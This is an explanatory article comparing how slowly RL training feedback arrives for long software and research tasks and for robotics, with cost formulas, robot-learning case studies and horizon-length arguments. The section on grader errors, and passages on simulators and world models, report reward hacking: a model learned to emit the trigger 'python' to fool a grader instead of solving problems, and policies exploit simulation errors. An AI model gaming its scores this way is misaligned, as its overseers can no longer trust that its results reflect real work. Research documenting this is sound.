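# Do long software and research tasks give AI training feedback as slowly as robotics does?

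## What makes feedback slow, and why it matters for AI training

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Robots learned slowly by this method, partly because each practice attempt takes real time, wears out equipment and is hard to score. AI companies now use RL on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they want those models to master longer tasks, such as building a whole program from a written description or running a machine-learning experiment and deciding what to try next. Such work can take a skilled person days. How fast a model can learn it depends on the time, money and checking effort needed to get one trustworthy score.

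### How a model learns from scores

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state to the score. The model acts inside an environment, which for a programming task is usually a copy of a code repository with the tools to edit and run it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the companies that build these environments, and found that replicas of websites, spreadsheets and financial terminals are also used. At the end, a grader scores the work. The grader may be a set of automated tests, a measurement such as running time, a person, or a second model that marks the result against a list of criteria.

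A single score means little, since 0.6 could be excellent on one task and poor on another. Many training systems therefore compare attempts at the same task. In the cycle that *ROSE* (2026) describes, the system launches a group of episodes from one starting state, lets the model act turn by turn in each, and scores every episode as it finishes. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and sends the new weights to the machines that will run the next group. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns each score into an "advantage":

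advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug four times, and one attempt passes the tests (score 1) while three fail (score 0). The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the passing attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the steps of the passing attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

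Hard tasks therefore need large groups of attempts. When a model succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 4 has about an 8% chance of containing a success, compared with about 73% for a group of 64. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model completes at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

The attempts also need to be recent. On-policy learning uses fresh attempts by the current version of the model, while off-policy learning uses old or borrowed ones. Old attempts include mistakes that the current version no longer makes, and they don't show its new ones. A company can reuse the same text across training runs, but it must keep paying for new on-policy attempts as the model changes.

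### Five problems under one name

"Slow feedback" can mean any of five things, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

The most obvious problem is waiting time. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained models to build entire software repositories from written specifications. With a 122-billion-weight model, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average. Training compared the scores of 16 attempts at each task, so it had to wait for the slowest one. The average group of 16 took 2.96 hours, and nearly one in ten took four hours or more. Uneven attempt lengths cause trouble on smaller programming tasks too. In *Libra* (2026), the longest tenth of attempts accounted for more than half of all the time spent on attempts. In a bug-fixing experiment in *PEARL* (2026), producing attempts took 81.8% of the training time, even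 with four times as many graphics processors (GPUs) working on attempts as on updating the model.

Engineers can avoid some of the wait by updating the model on finished attempts while others are still running, but the late attempts then come from an outdated version of the model. Chengxi Taylor of the RL company General Reasoning reported in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), that training normally tolerates a lag of up to eight updates, though this is one team's experience. On Alibaba's largest model, Wang and colleagues completed 48 updates in 75.42 hours, or one about every hour and a half. At that pace, eight updates take about half a day, and an attempt lasting a week would arrive more than a hundred updates late. Taylor concluded that with attempts that long, the GPUs must sit idle unless a second model, called a critic, estimates the score before the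 attempt ends. Any mistakes the critic makes then affect the training.

An episode's cost is separate from how long it takes. One machine running overnight costs less than a thousand identical machines running for ten minutes. The cost includes the computing the model needs to choose its steps, the machines that execute them, and the grading. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of about $2,400 in computing per task over the course of RL training. Building a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, so training on it can cost more than building it.

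The delay between a decision and its consequence also matters, because it makes it harder to work out which of many steps raised or lowered the final score. This is called the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts a typical episode of tool use at between 10 and more than 100 turns, with one score at the end. The training algorithm GRPO gives every step in an episode the same advantage, so if a wrong command at turn 3 ruins the attempt, dozens of sensible later steps receive the same penalty. The difficulty depends on the number of decisions rather than the time they take, so a hundred quick commands in five minutes can pose a harder credit problem than one decision followed by a day of computing.

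Software allows a remedy for this that is mostly unavailable in the physical world. An engineer can save the environment just before a doubtful step, let the model take that step in one copy and an alternative in another, and run both copies to the end. Zhang shows that the average difference in score is an unbiased measure of what the step contributed relative to the alternative, provided that the saved state is complete and everything afterwards runs under the same conditions. But each replay requires running another partial episode, and saving the state can be difficult. Wang and colleagues had no general way to pause a running attempt and resume it later with the commercial coding tools in Alibaba's system.

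Unreliable grading makes feedback costly in a less visible way, because the score may arrive quickly and be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. When errors are random, the useful part of the signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (share of bad work accepted) − (share of good work rejected)

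A grader that passes 20% of incorrect attempts and fails 20% of correct ones has J = 0.6, and theory predicts that the model learns at about 60% of the normal speed. The loss in final performance can be small. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed the test results of randomly chosen groups of attempts at short Python exercises. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the trained model scored within about one percentage point of a model trained on clean results, although at 20% the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three points.

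Grader errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous than random ones. In one arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python", and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. The model had learned to produce the trigger and had stopped solving the problems. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Random errors mainly increase the number of attempts needed, because extra attempts can average them out, but extra attempts with an exploitable grader give the model more chances to find the flaw.

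The remaining problem is how many copies can run at once. For ordinary software, the number can be high. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes up to 10,000 isolated, resettable environments running in parallel, including simulated phones and desktop computers. Individual machines reach their limits first. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that 256 environments on one machine competed for disk and processor time, and that spreading them over two machines largely restored the speed. Adding hardware solves that problem, but it is expensive when every copy needs its own GPU, and it doesn't help when an attempt depends on something engineers cannot duplicate, such as a particular expert's time.

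### The bill for one training example

A simple formula connects several of these quantities. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, express the execution time needed for one training example, meaning one task that the model attempts as a group, as

cost = N × T × c

where N is the number of attempts, T the number of steps in each attempt, and c the number of seconds the environment needs to execute a step. Take 64 attempts of 20 steps each. If each step takes 200 seconds, the total is 64 × 20 × 200 = 256,000 seconds, or about 71 machine-hours. At 15 seconds a step it is 19,200 seconds, or about 5.3 machine-hours. The two step times are rounded from Zhou and colleagues' measurements on full-size and miniature machine-learning competition tasks. The group of 64 is illustrative, and their own training used groups of 4.

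If each of the 64 attempts runs on its own machine, the wait falls from 71 hours to 67 minutes at 200 seconds a step, and from 5.3 hours to 5 minutes at 15 seconds a step. The total machine time is still 71 hours in the first case and 5.3 hours in the second, because the same work is split among 64 machines. Adding more machines cannot reduce the wait below T × c, because the steps within an attempt depend on one another and must run in order.

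In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) make the same point about small delays: "Parallelism does not remove this cost". They found that each 150-step attempt took 19.1 seconds longer with the slowest way of hosting a coding environment than with the fastest, which adds up to 5,316 machine-hours over a million attempts. They work for Daytona, which sells such hosting, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but that doesn't affect the multiplication.

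A training run also needs many examples. Wang and colleagues used 32 tasks for every update of the model. At 71 machine-hours per task, one update would need about 2,300 machine-hours of execution, and the next update would need fresh attempts. The formula counts only the time the environment spends executing steps. It leaves out the time the model takes to produce them and the delay from a grader that is slow or needs a person.

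Reducing the total time requires reducing one of the three factors, and each reduction has a drawback. Smaller groups more often contain no success to learn from. Fewer steps mean a shorter task, which may not teach the skills that a long one needs. Faster steps usually require a smaller or simpler environment, and what works there may fail in the full-size one.

### The disagreement, and its link to takeoff speed

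In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert leans towards pessimism about training models from start to finish on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days. Lambert thinks the work would resemble complex robotics research, where RL on the whole task is not the leading method. Lambert argues that RL needs many tries at a problem, and that these become harder to arrange or run side by side as the problem gets harder. When Lambert was writing, a training episode on a mathematics or coding problem ran to between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wang and colleagues have since trained Alibaba's largest model on episodes of about 700,000 tokens, and its score on a test of building repositories rose from 52.5% to 58.5%, so RL can evidently work at that length. Those episodes lasted hours, though, and tasks whose results take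 days remain a harder case.

The opposing argument is that engineers can do things with software that they cannot do with a robot arm. They can copy it to run more attempts in parallel, and reset it exactly so that every attempt starts from the same point, which helps with credit assignment. They can shorten the task or shrink its data to save time and money, and they can have a model judge the result when a full run or a proper check would take too long. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this reasoning to AI research in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. A company could give its model thousands of small, automatically checkable research tasks, such as training a tiny language model on eight GPUs, and Greenblatt expects much of the skill to carry over to full-size research. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objects that some of the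 most valuable research is not like these tasks. Discovering scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance, meant first deciding what to investigate, and the reward for a good decision came much later. Greenblatt concedes that it is an open question how well the skill would carry over.

Their exchange matters because of takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might take a year or so, and a slow one might take decades.

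AI research consists largely of long digital tasks, and AI systems already do a growing part of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes them as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. If companies can get trustworthy scores on research tasks quickly and at low cost, they can train each generation of models to be better at building the next, and progress could become self-reinforcing, as Greenblatt expects. Slow scores would be harder to overcome than expensive ones, because a company with enough money can buy more machines and run more attempts, but it can't shorten an experiment that needs three weeks to show whether an idea was any good.

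## Robot learning: the standard case of slow feedback

### What one attempt costs

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the time, joint movement and human attention that a robot's practice took. They built a small arm from 3D-printed parts and had it move a cube from a table to a tray and back. An attempt could last up to 48 seconds. The arm then took about 5 seconds to return to its starting pose, and a camera system checked where the cube was. Returning and checking took about a quarter of the robot's time. Under the simpler of two rules for deciding what to try next, each success took 50 seconds of robot time, 7,690 degrees of joint movement (a rough measure of wear) and 2.3 seconds of a person's attention. The arm made 79 valid attempts in 51 minutes and wasn't yet learning from them.

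Before a robot can try again, someone or something has to reset the scene. Telrandhe and Sharma avoided most of this work by choosing two tasks that undo each other, but a person still had to step in when the arm knocked the cube out of reach. The arm's starting position also mattered. In an early version, each attempt began wherever the last one had ended, and the arm failed to place the cube all five times because every demonstration it had learned from began at the same pose. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that learning without resets is harder, and much harder when the robot learns from camera images.

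Practice also wears down the robot. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2021) collects lessons from years of robot experiments at Google. In one experiment, wear on a gripper's fingers made the best policy (the learned controller that turns sensor readings into movements) perform 5% worse in as few as 800 grasps. A walking policy can stop working after a few weeks because the robot's body no longer responds as it did during training. Learning by trial and error adds to the wear because the robot tries random movements, and jerky ones can damage its gears and motors. Engineers therefore limit where an arm may move and stop it when it hits something, which also limits what it can discover. In most experiments up to 2021, one person watched one robot throughout.

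Even after finishing an attempt, a robot has to determine from its sensors whether it succeeded, whereas a video game provides a score automatically. Ibarz and colleagues describe researchers attaching a motion sensor to a door to detect whether a robot had opened it, and using a motion-capture system to measure how fast a robot walked. Each solution served one task, so a robot learning a hundred tasks might need a hundred solutions.

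### Two attempts to solve the problem with more robots

Google tried running many robots at once. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) used between 6 and 14 arms to collect about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months. The data trained a neural network to predict whether a movement would end in a successful grasp, a method closely related to RL. People only switched the system on and changed the objects in the bins. The system scored each attempt automatically by checking whether the gripper's fingers had closed fully. If they hadn't, they were probably holding something. To detect thin objects, the arm also dropped whatever it held, and the system compared pictures of the bin before and after the drop.

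The arms improved slowly, even though their task was only to pick up objects. On objects they had never practised with, the trained system failed 20% of the time, compared with 69% for random movements. In a harder test, emptying a bin, a network trained on about half the data failed on 25% of the first 30 grasps, and one trained on all of it failed on 17.5%. The second month of practice thus removed less than a third of the remaining failures.

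*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a later, more ambitious Google project that trained robots to move misplaced rubbish between recycling, compost and landfill bins. The robots gathered 9,527 hours of experience over 24 months. They made most of their attempts in "robot classrooms", where 20 robots practised at 20 waste stations and made 540,000 attempts in four months, or roughly 225 per robot per day. Another 23 robots in three office buildings added only 32,500 attempts, partly because they had to wait for people to throw things away.

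Staff rearranged the waste several times a day and used images to label each attempt a success or a failure. The robots collected data for about a week between updates of the policy. The final policy sorted 84% of misplaced objects in the classroom tests, compared with 67% for a version that had practised only in simulation. Getting this real-world practice for one job took two years, a fleet of robots and a staff.

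### How simulation makes practice cheap

A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move under gravity, contact and the force of motors. An engineer gives it the robot's shape, weight and joints, along with the ground or objects around it. The policy then reads simulated sensors and chooses a movement, the engine calculates what happens over the next fraction of a second, and the program computes a reward. This repeats until the robot falls or runs out of time, and then the program resets it to a standing position.

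The advantage comes from running many copies. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of four-legged robots on a single GPU. Training took under 4 minutes for flat ground and under 20 for stairs, slopes and obstacles, while earlier systems for rough ground had needed between 12 and 120 hours. If 4,000 robots each contribute half a second of movement to each of 1,500 updates, the total is

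4,000 × 0.5 × 1,500 = 3,000,000 seconds

or about 830 hours of walking. Google's waste-sorting fleet took two years to gather a little over eleven times as much. Walking from simple sensor readings is an easy case, though, because simulating camera images typically slows the process at least tenfold.

Rudin and colleagues also adjusted the difficulty of the terrain automatically. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved to a harder one for its next attempt, and one that made little progress moved back to an easier one. Steps ranged from 5 centimetres high at the easiest level to 20 at the hardest. Because thousands of robots were practising, some were always at a useful level.

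Every simulator gets some things wrong, so a policy that relies on its exact physics may fail on a real robot. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the physics from one simulated robot to the next. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a different ground friction, between 0.5 and 1.25, added errors to its sensor readings and pushed it every ten seconds. *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, by Margolis, Yang and colleagues, also varied the robot's load, balance and motor strength. The policy has to work across the whole range of conditions, which researchers hope includes those of the real robot. The four-legged robot in the second paper was trained only in simulation and then ran outdoors at up to 3.9 metres per second, on ground that included grass, ice and gravel.

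On a real robot, the delay between a sensor reading and the movement that responds to it needs similar treatment. Ibarz and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on simulated walking and grasping. Both learned well with no delay but failed when the delay grew. Engineers now often simulate delays during training or give the policy its recent readings and movements as input.

Simulation also helps because it provides the exact position of every object. Margolis and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy with access to facts such as the true friction of the ground, then trained a "student" to imitate it using only the sensors on the real robot. The hardest part of the learning therefore took place with complete information.

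### Why walking transferred better than handling objects

The sim-to-real gap is the loss in performance when a policy leaves the simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define it for a given policy as

gap = |average score in simulation − average score in reality|

A policy that succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality has a gap of 35 percentage points. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because a robust policy can tolerate some errors. But more training can widen the gap, since a policy may earn high scores by exploiting mistakes in the simulated physics. This is a form of reward hacking that exploits a flaw in the environment rather than in the grader.

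In simulations of walking, much of the error comes from a few quantities, such as the friction and shape of the ground and the robot's weight, and engineers can vary all of them. Hands are harder to simulate because they touch objects at many points, soft materials bend, and a contact can stick at one moment and slip at the next. Simulators approximate all this to run quickly. *One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) describes finger movements that look stable in simulation but make a real hand lose its grip permanently. Cloth is even harder to simulate. In tests for *SimWeaver* (2026), one existing simulator became unstable and the robot failed to grasp a garment, while another let cloth and solid objects pass through each other.

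Google's waste-sorting team had the same problem with empty crisp bags. The gripper could hardly ever pick up a simulated bag that was flat and rigid, but a rigid, crumpled one was so easy that the policy didn't learn to press down and pinch. In early experiments without flexible objects, the policy stopped trying as soon as it detected a crisp bag, even a real one, so Herzog and colleagues had to simulate bags that bend.

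Robots can learn to handle real objects by training only in simulation. In *VIRAL*, Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 GPUs to train a humanoid robot to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. The real robot succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials. Yet they think the approach likely can't be extended to general-purpose work in the near future. They say engineers can simulate scooping rice or cutting garlic, but each material needs its own careful tuning, and doing this for everything in a home could take more work than collecting real data. Their doubts deserve some weight because they had just succeeded with simulation themselves.

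### The human work behind cheap attempts

Simulated attempts are easy to run, but someone has to design what the robot practises. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) argues that this design work, rather than the learning algorithm, is the main bottleneck. Engineers decide what the robot can sense, which movements it can choose, how the simulation behaves and what earns a reward, and they often revise these choices many times.

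The reward for Rudin and colleagues' walking robot had nine terms. The main ones rewarded it for following speed commands. Others penalised joint strain, sudden movements and collisions, or encouraged longer steps. The humanoid needed separate rewards for walking, placing, grasping and turning. Its designers also steered the simulated robot through 200 demonstrations and started practice attempts from moments within them. These starting points raised the teacher policy's success rate from less than 10% to nearly 95%, so extra computing alone would have been a poor substitute for that human help.

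Xue and colleagues say that, for a particular task, a few days of good demonstrations on a real robot can often work better than months of work on a simulation. A person who steers a robot through a task shows it what success looks like, so nobody has to write a reward function.

Newer tools reduce the work of building simulations. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) describes an interactive program that its developers used to create 18 simulated tasks involving cables, cloth and other materials. A user still has to compare the simulation with the real task and adjust it until the two look alike. *RFW-A* (2026) automates more of the work, using AI agents to generate 400,000 simulated objects with moving parts, in 500 categories. Policies trained on 500 simulated demonstrations per task then worked with real objects without further training, and more varied simulated objects improved the results. The tests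 included only ten real trials per policy on each of five tasks, so it's too early to tell how widely this will work.

### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

Robots that handle objects commonly start with a vision-language-action model instead of random movements. The model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and it learns mainly by imitating people's demonstrations. The datasets are now very large. The one behind Guo, Jin and colleagues' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) contains more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, over ten times the experience Google's waste-sorting fleet gathered.

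RL then improves what the model can already do. The robotics company Physical Intelligence began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let its robots practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π∗0.6* that this practice more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. People still labelled the outcomes and sometimes took control to correct mistakes.

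Robots can now improve with very little practice. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to refine its movements. The learning was off-policy, so the system could reuse old attempts and human corrections. Within minutes to a few hours of practice, robots became up to three times faster at the hardest part of tasks such as plugging in a cable, and success at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%. A person still marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The practice refined one delicate step, and a few hours were enough only because the model had already learned so much from demonstrations.

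Simulation can likewise reduce the practice robots need in the real world. Ibarz and colleagues describe an earlier grasping system that succeeded 70% of the time after training without any real grasps. Training on 5,000 real grasps raised this to 91%, a success rate that had previously taken more than 500,000.

Some researchers now replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from robot videos to predict what the camera will see after each movement. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a policy practised in a world model while a second model classified each generated video as a success or failure. On real robots, this policy succeeded up to 2 times as often as one trained in a conventional simulator and up to 18 times as often as one trained only by imitation. A success rate can rise 18-fold only if it starts below 6%, so the comparison with the simulator is more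 informative. With world models, engineers don't have to write the physics by hand, but a policy can again exploit errors in its training environment by learning to reach situations where the predictions are too favourable.

Lambert's comparison with robotics therefore holds up fairly well. The strongest systems for handling objects learn mostly from demonstrations, and RL improves the parts that imitation does badly. But practice on real robots has become much less of an obstacle once a robot has a good starting point.

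### Six questions for any training task

The six questions below distinguish slow practice on a physical robot from fast practice in simulation, and they apply equally to digital tasks. They concern only how easily a model can practise, so a policy trained in a simulator that does well on all six can still fail in the real world.

| Can an attempt be... | Physical robot | Simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
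| Reset? | Slowly, and often by hand | Instantly, to almost any starting point |
| Copied? | Only with another robot and workspace | Yes, thousands of times on one GPU |
| Sped up? | Hardly, because the machine moves in real time | Yes, though camera images and complex contact slow it down |
| Fully observed? | No, sensors miss things and readings arrive late | Yes, the program knows the position of everything |
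| Failed safely? | Only within limits, since falls and collisions cause damage | Yes |
| Scored automatically? | For some tasks, with special sensors; otherwise people label the result | Yes, once someone has designed a sound reward |

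## Do long tasks require long training episodes?

An environment that is easy to copy, reset and score can still give slow feedback if the task takes a long time. A model that must do a week of work before it is scored gets no feedback until that work is done. Training for long tasks can avoid this delay only if the model can learn most of what they require from shorter ones.

### Cotra's multiplier

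The best-known argument that long tasks need long episodes comes from a forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The estimate multiplies three quantities:

training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. The term in brackets is the number of useful pieces of feedback the model needs, which grows with its number of weights, P. K and α are constants. H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model's weights made it better or worse.

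Cotra measured H in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of activity at roughly human speed. A fast computer might run years of subjective time in a few hours. A long horizon therefore increases the computation needed, but it forces a long wait only when an attempt depends on something that can't run faster, such as a person or a slow experiment.

The effective horizon depends on more than the length of an episode. The full definition, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project quotes in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, also includes rare scores, noisy scores, chance, and unusual but very important situations. An unreliable grader can therefore lengthen the horizon, just as slow consequences can.

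One of Cotra's examples is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. Judging how well it learns takes about an hour of play, so H is 3,600 seconds. The model has about 3 billion weights and performs 10^11 operations per second of play. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, it needs

1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10

or 65 billion pieces of feedback. Multiplying by an hour of play for each gives about 2 × 10^25 operations, which Cotra priced at $200 million. The table applies the same formula to a shorter and a longer horizon.

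| Effective horizon | Operations | Cost at Cotra's 2020 price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 × 10^23 | $2 million |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10^25 | $200 million |
| 1 day | 6 × 10^26 | $6 billion |

Lengthening the horizon from 30 seconds to a day multiplies the training computation by 2,880, even though the model is no larger and needs no more pieces of feedback. Cotra's median estimates for training transformative AI were about 10^31 operations with a typical horizon of 32 seconds, 3 × 10^34 with 8.8 hours, and 10^38 with a year.

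Cotra took horizons of months or years seriously because transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training is far less efficient. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, practised for 400,000 subjective years, whereas professional players train for a few years. A company would therefore need to train a model to learn quickly. To find out which of two versions learns a months-long skill faster, it would have to let both spend those months learning, at least in subjective time.

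Cotra also saw ways around the problem. People can reward a sensible step long before its final result arrives, much as adults praise children for doing homework. A model can combine short steps of reasoning into long plans. The part of a skill that needs slow feedback may also be small. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 learned with a horizon of about 2 minutes, though games lasted about 20. Its excellent short-range fighting made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

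The average horizon depends heavily on what share of the training examples are long. Even if only 1% of them took a subjective year each, the average would be at least 3.7 days. In another calculation, Cotra assumed that a share q of the examples last one second, the same share of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 80% and 4.4 years if q is 20%. Cotra was very uncertain which kind of mixture was realistic.

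### How much one score can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises a similar concern, based on how much information a model receives during training. In pre-training, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ord estimates that each token gives the model about 3 bits of information for most of this stage. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, the model receives at most one bit for a whole attempt.

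An attempt of 10,000 tokens then provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens provides at most 0.000001 bits per token. Ord thinks a million tokens per attempt is a reasonable guess for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 model could complete half the time. On such tasks, RL provides roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same amount of computing.

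Even one bit is optimistic. If the model succeeds with probability p, the score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

which equals 1 when p is 50% but only about 0.14 when p is 2%. Hard tasks therefore combine long attempts with scores that are nearly always the same.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord qualifies them. A grader that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit. The information also differs in value, since knowing whether its program worked helps a model far more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Alibaba's success with very long episodes shows that sparse information doesn't prevent useful learning. Ord suspects that it instead makes the learning less broad. Pre-training improves thousands of skills that nobody singled out, while RL may mainly improve performance on the tasks a company chooses.

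*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, responds to a companion argument of Ord's rather than to the information count. Ord argues that RL helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, and that it takes about 10,000 times more RL computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model is in use. Epoch AI accepts much of the first claim but treats the 10,000 figure with caution, because Ord read it off charts whose computing axes had no numbers. A better training algorithm can also change the result, and in one study it more than doubled the improvement for each increase in computing.

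In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, according to Epoch AI. That December, a newer one needed about 5 million. Each attempt still gives at most one bit of feedback, but if attempts shrink as much in training as they did on this test, getting that bit takes less than an eighth as many tokens. Companies can then use the saved tokens on harder tasks, which tend to need longer attempts.

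### Measuring the cost of a longer horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested the multiplier directly in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. Their model labeled one handwritten digit at a time and earned a point for each correct answer. The digits came in random order, so no answer affected the next one. The researchers varied how many of the latest answers shared the credit for each point, a number they call the horizon (h), from 1 to 256. With h = 1, only the answer that earned the point received credit. Longer horizons also gave credit to irrelevant earlier answers, which made learning noisier.

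Their theory predicts that the noise in each update has the form

task noise + credit noise × (h + 1/h − 2)

The bracketed term is zero when h = 1 and about 254 when h = 256. Training can cancel the extra noise by averaging over proportionally more samples, so the number of samples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The number of samples the model needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less so at short horizons and for larger models.

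The fixed part matters most at short horizons. Suppose a task needs 1,000 samples regardless of horizon, plus 10 for each step. Lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 10 raises the total only from 1,010 to 1,100, but going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 raises it from 11,000 to 101,000. Cotra's simple multiplication therefore overstates the samples needed at short horizons and becomes more accurate at long ones. Hilton and colleagues also found that a longer horizon mostly increased the amount of training needed by a similar factor at every model size, as Cotra had assumed, though their largest models hadn't trained long enough to be sure.

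In the digit experiment, the reward arrived immediately and the model never had to discover a rare successful sequence. The result therefore measures how much extra training is needed when credit is spread over too many steps, but not how much is needed for exploration. Exploration makes long tasks harder than this formula predicts, while replaying attempts from saved states could make them easier. Hilton and colleagues also estimated that a model needs about 2,000 times as much training on one-against-one Dota 2 as a model of the same size needs on the digit task with h = 1. A longer horizon could explain some of that difference, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

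They also found that if an environment is expensive to run, it is usually wasteful to train a much cheaper model in it, because a larger model needs fewer interactions to reach the same score. But in one video game, they estimated that even an infinitely large model would still need about half as many interactions as the largest model they trained.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, questions whether anyone can use the multiplier for forecasting. Balancing a pole gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, so a direct calculation could imply that learning to run a company takes a hundred million times as much training. But someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback far sooner. Some might come from a meeting that goes badly, for example. The researcher found that theory weakly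 supports the multiplier and that the measurements are inconclusive, and thought that practice on easier or related tasks could greatly reduce the number of long examples needed. The size of that reduction remains uncertain because nobody knew how to divide a long task into short lessons and determine how much each one contributed.

### Building long problems from short ones

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tried to teach long reasoning using only short problems. They linked school-level arithmetic questions so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter's pay determines the price of a wallet, the money still needed to buy it determines the length of a letter, and the model must calculate how many pages the letter-writer writes in a year. Training rewarded only the final answer.

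They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small language model with about 3 billion weights, on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five. Each stage had 200 samples and 200 training steps. This progression, called a curriculum, resembles the terrain that became harder as the simulated walking robots improved. They trained the comparison models with the same amount of computing on single problems only, five-problem chains only, or a random mix of lengths. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

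| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The untrained model answered 82.8% of single problems correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains (0.828 × 0.828), but it solved only 35%. Practice on single problems barely helped with chains. Solving chains evidently takes additional skills, which Motwani and colleagues say include keeping track of intermediate results. That counts against the most optimistic view, that a model that masters every short task can automatically do long ones.

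Training only on the longest chains failed for a different reason. The model succeeded too rarely to learn. If each step succeeds half the time, a five-step attempt succeeds about 3% of the time and a 20-step attempt about once in a million. The number of attempts needed for a useful update therefore grows exponentially with length. With a curriculum, the model has nearly mastered the first 19 steps when it first attempts the twentieth, so most failures occur at the new step. Motwani and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed per update then grows only in proportion to length. They also show that scoring every step reduces that number similarly, which is why splitting a software project into separately tested parts is appealing.

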